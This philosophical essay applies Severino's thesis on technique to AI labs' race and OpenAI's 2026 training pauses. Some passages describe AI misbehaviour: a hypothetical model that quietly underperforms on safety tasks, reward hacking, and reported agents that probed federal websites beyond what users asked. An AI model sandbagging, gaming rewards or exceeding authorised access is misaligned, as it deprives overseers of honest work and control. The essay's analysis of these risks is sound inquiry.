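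Bignotti proposes conscience as the remedy. She takes from Hans Jonas the principle that people should act so that genuinely human life can continue on Earth, even where they cannot foresee all the effects of their actions. She also draws on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's idea that, before any norm, a person is already oriented towards what they consider just. The great powers, she argues, depend on practices that people repeat indefinitely, and they cannot accommodate someone who refuses. Coxon refused, rejecting the excuse that "it doesn't depend on me". Bignotti calls his gesture an Achilles' heel in the system and compares it to conscientious objection.

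Severino's account gives little reason to expect resigning to work. The company can replace a researcher who leaves, and if the most worried researchers leave, those who stay will be less worried on average. Severino also denied that free action exists, so he could not have thought that a resignation would interrupt the process. Bignotti needs to reject that part of his thought, but she does not say so.

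One can defend her without it, because a resignation may matter more for starting a public argument than for stopping work. Italian men who refused military service went to prison until a 1972 law allowed them to do civilian service instead. Their refusals brought the issue to public attention, but only legislation made refusal a realistic choice for others. If objection in AI companies follows the same course, its success will depend on Irti's kind of power as well as on conscience.

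Bignotti turned to politics in a second column on 18 September, *Superintelligenze e principio del limite*. She presented Severino's view more exactly, as a struggle in which technocracy is bound to overtake capitalism, although neither will prevail permanently. She described Silicon Valley and the state as rival powers. Silicon Valley should, at least in theory, reject every limit on development, while the state exists to impose limits. But she argued that they had swapped roles. American politicians, protectionist until then, had adopted unrestrained technological liberalism, while the big technology companies had begun to slow down, for reasons she considered ethical but inevitably also economic.

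Severino's thesis explains the politicians' half of the swap more easily than the companies' half. A government that sees AI as a way to defeat its adversaries has a motive to drop the limits it would otherwise impose, and Bignotti mentions the aim of shutting adversaries out.

To get beyond the deadlock, Bignotti draws on the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could prove it false. Such a limit helps knowledge grow. Bignotti concludes that limits in general open up possibilities, because they let people decide and not merely optimise. She also describes AI as a tool whose structure includes limits, although Severino thought it an illusion to regard technique as a tool.

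But Popper's limit applies to theories and does not require researchers to leave anything unbuilt. When an experiment refutes a theory, scientists look for a better one, which may well give them more power over the world. Severino could welcome this as a description of how technique grows. A ban on training a dangerous model would be a different kind of limit, and someone would have to impose it on people who want the model. Bignotti does ask who decides on, defines and defends the limit. These are Irti's questions, and they make sense only if the answer is not always technique.

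## Where the analogy with AI holds and where it fails

In the Giornale di Brescia's *Borghesi*, an interview of 26 November 2026, the journalist Marco Tedoldi described AI as a technique that "seems to escape human control". People who say this can mean at least three things:

- **Loss of control by competition.** No developer can slow down without losing to rivals, although every machine obeys its owner.
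- **Loss of control by machine autonomy.** An AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not want and cannot stop.
- **Inevitability.** Western nihilism, in Severino's sense of the word, makes the rule of technique unavoidable, whatever companies and governments agree.

Commentators tend to merge these claims. When Coxon left Anthropic, he complained about both a race and its destination, a self-improving superintelligence. Bignotti responded with Severino's image of the "inclined plane", which suggests the outcome is already settled.

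The claims imply different remedies. A treaty that every laboratory kept would end the competition, but it would not make an unreliable model reliable. Even a company with no rivals could lose control of its own system. If the rule of technique is inevitable, treaties and better engineering can only delay it.

### Two laboratories in a race

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Anthropic, by contrast, said that its most capable models would not need a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety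 standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public.

Severino's argument starts from powers whose ends exclude one another, as those of Christianity and capitalism do. OpenAI and Anthropic fit this premise badly. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic is unlikely to disagree with that aim. But they cannot both hold the lead, which attracts customers and investors. This rivalry is probably enough for the rest of the argument to apply, since companies with the same aim can still drive each other out of business.

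The case fits much better with Severino's claim that each rival has to keep strengthening its part of the Apparatus, even when its own values get in the way. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. A rival without this monitoring could use that power for something else. Both companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* observed that neither was stopping.

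A small example shows how much of the argument rivalry alone can support. Suppose two laboratories each give a joint pause 3 points and a joint race 1 point. Racing while the other pauses is worth 4, and pausing while the other races is worth 0. Whatever the other laboratory does, racing brings one point more than pausing. So both race and get 1 point each, although both could have had 3 by pausing. This result does not depend on a machine disobeying anyone or on what either laboratory believes about being and nothing.

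If an authority takes 2 points from any laboratory that races, each laboratory does better to pause, whatever the other does. Racing while the other pauses then earns 2 points, less than the 3 for a joint pause. Racing while the other also races earns −1, less than the 0 for pausing alone. Competition therefore prevents a developer from stopping *alone*, but developers can still stop together when an authority penalizes racing.

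Severino would ask who imposes the penalty. A government could, but governments also compete with each other. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had told reporters in August that the industry needed tools for coordinating the pace "across labs and across countries". An agreement between two American companies would leave the same problem between the United States and China.

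Antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete, sometimes makes it harder for laboratories to agree to slow down. According to the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*, Altman told employees that the company might slow down and seek coordination with other laboratories, but an industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges. This supports Irti's position, because legislators helped create the pressure that keeps the laboratories racing, and they could write an exemption for safety agreements.

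The case is least clear on whether growth has become the end. Altman and Brockman use the belief that people should remain in control of the future to justify both continuing to build AI and limiting how capable it becomes relative to people. A statement of principles cannot show whether a company will accept such a limit. If it does, its original end still governs the means. If it finds a reason every year to build the next model anyway, Severino's description fits it better.

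### A model that does less than it can

Suppose a laboratory gives its model two sets of equally hard coding tasks, describing one as safety research and the other as work on making models more capable. The model does worse on the safety tasks, and its responses don't mention that it is holding back.

Severino says that technique has an end because the people who use it come to work for the growth of power, whatever they originally wanted. He does not attribute wishes to machines, and the Apparatus, which includes institutions as well as devices, cannot plan anything because it has no point of view. The model does better work when the stated purpose is more capability, but that does not show technique pursuing its own growth in his sense. A model that quietly does less than it can is a defective means, and a laboratory that cared only about power would want to repair it.

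Whether Severino's argument about competition is right therefore does not depend on whether AI models obey. This limits what his critics can conclude. Penrose thought the danger lay in human misuse, not in machines taking over. Even if he was right, companies could still come to serve the growth of the tools they control.

One known fault in AI training somewhat resembles the inversion of means and end. OpenAI lists "reward hacking" among its risks: a model learns to score highly in training without achieving what its trainers intended. The score, which was a means of teaching the model, becomes the model's goal. But in Severino's inversion, people's own purposes change, often without their noticing. Trainers who recognize reward hacking as a fault still have their original purpose.

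Competition can still make machine autonomy more likely. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes incidents from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, went beyond what users had asked while searching federal websites. On 28 September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistent agents, but such agents are also more likely to look for a way round a restriction. A company racing its competitors has a reason to increase persistence and less time to study the effects. Severino's argument does not guarantee this causal link, which engineers can investigate.

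Elisa Buzzi (2025), who teaches at the University of Brescia, questions in *La questione della tecnica* whether AI needs its own discussion. She observes that until three or four years earlier every debate about technology concentrated on genetic engineering and enhancement, and that now everything revolves around AI. Public attention, which shifts ever more quickly, moved on before anyone had solved the ethical problems of biotechnology. People are so busy learning how each new device works that they have no time to ask what it means. She thinks the underlying questions about human beings, ethics, law and politics are largely the same for both technologies.

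Her observation partly supports Severino, who meant his thesis to cover technique as a whole and would expect it to fit gene editing as well as chatbots. But a thesis that fits both cannot explain why AI in particular should alarm anyone. An engineered gene can spread against its makers' wishes, but it does not work out how to get into a website. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models", and no earlier technology could take over its own supervision in this way. Machine autonomy is most of what is new about AI, and Severino's argument does not cover it.

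### Vattimo on who drives technique

Rivalry alone does not make the rule of technique inevitable, because rivals sometimes reach agreements. Severino thinks such agreements cannot last, since without an eternal truth no prohibition has more authority than the will of whoever is strong enough to lift it. Gianni Vattimo, the Turin philosopher of "weak thought", agreed that there are no eternal truths but did not think that the rule of technique follows from this.

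Caiano (2024), in *Ontologia e tecnica*, compares Severino with Vattimo. Vattimo thought that being has a history instead of a fixed structure, and that any truth that claims to be absolute arises from particular social conditions. He called himself a nihilist in this sense and found the idea liberating, because people who know that the present order is a product of history can try to change it. Severino thought that the old absolutes held technique back and that their fall sets it free. Vattimo expected nearly the opposite, because he thought that domination through technique depends on people accepting the existing order as a plain fact. Losing their faith in fixed structures should therefore help them resist it.

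Vattimo also denied that technique has any internal tendency to grow. He argued that it requires "choices, investments, decisions", and so remains tied to power and class struggle. Because technique looks like an impersonal force, people cannot see whom to fight, which suits those who can use it for their own ends.

This describes the training of a large model quite well. Someone approves the budget, someone signs the contract for the chips, and someone decides how much computing power to spend on monitoring. These choices can be real and still all lead to the same result. Vattimo thought that the ruling classes consciously guide the process. In September 2026, however, Altman was saying the industry had to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). If executives like Altman guide the process, it is odd that they need a pact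 to do what they say they want. A follower of Vattimo could answer that they do not really want it, and that talk of restraint is useful to a company about to sell its shares. Severino's argument from rivalry explains the same behaviour without assuming that anyone is insincere.

Severino answered Vattimo directly in 1986, on a television programme that Vattimo presented. He said that believing in history means believing that things come from nothing and return to it, and that Vattimo's belief in freedom goes with this belief. Vattimo took history and freedom for granted, so in Severino's view he shared the conviction that gives rise to technique.

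Even if Severino was right that no limit is absolute, a limit can still last. The British have driven on the left for centuries without thinking it sacred. That rule is easy to keep because nobody gains by breaking it, whereas a laboratory may gain a great deal by breaking an agreement to pause. This difference comes from incentives, which a penalty can change, and has little to do with beliefs about being.

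### The halt of September 2026

OpenAI then stopped for a second time, pausing the training of its latest models hours after it disclosed, on Friday 25 September, that it was reviewing the incidents on federal websites, as KQED reports. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. On 23 October it announced that training had resumed, now without internet access, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

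On a simple reading, this counts against Severino. A company in a race put a value ahead of increasing its power, and did so alone. The company later said the halt had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on the website AI Today.

A follower of Severino could reply that safety was serving growth, and that pausing training did not mean giving it up. Training resumed within weeks, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for every stage from training to deployment. OpenAI had written in August that it wanted its safeguards to "scale with model capability", so that stronger protection would allow stronger models. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman defended the shift towards safety as worth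 the trade-off because it would maintain confidence that American companies were developing increasingly capable AI responsibly.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the halt nearly useless as evidence for either side. Suppose a laboratory devoted only to growth had an 80% chance of halting in these circumstances, because agents that wander into government websites are bad for business, and a laboratory that put people's safety first had a 90% chance. Someone who first thought the two descriptions equally likely should, after the halt, give the second a probability of about 53%. These figures are invented, but the result will be much the same whenever a laboratory would take the same action for safety as for growth.

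A better test would be a case where they conflict. A company might permanently abandon a model that it could control and sell at a profit, because the model would harm people outside the company. Or a group of states might cap AI capability for decades, although each could gain power by exceeding the cap. OpenAI's November proposal would not be enough, because Severino's followers could fairly call it a timetable for growth. It would let the limits change as confidence in safety improved and human abilities grew, and it did not specify the first threshold.

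States have occasionally given up a whole class of weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans one such class, and most of its members seem to have complied. A follower of Severino can answer that the Soviet Union secretly broke it, and that states with nuclear weapons gave up little. Both answers are fair, and they help to show that a renunciation would count against his thesis only if it lasted and the state lost real power by it.

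Severino's thesis includes no date by which a cap on AI would have to fail. If a cap held for fifty years, a follower could still say that it would fail in the fifty-first. Anyone who wants to use the thesis as a forecast about AI has to name a period after which they would admit that the forecast had failed.

Severino would probably have refused to test his thesis against the behaviour of companies, because he derived the destiny of technique from what the West believes about being. His followers can take the same position, but then they can't use the news as evidence for his thesis either. They can't dismiss OpenAI's halt and still cite its race with Anthropic.
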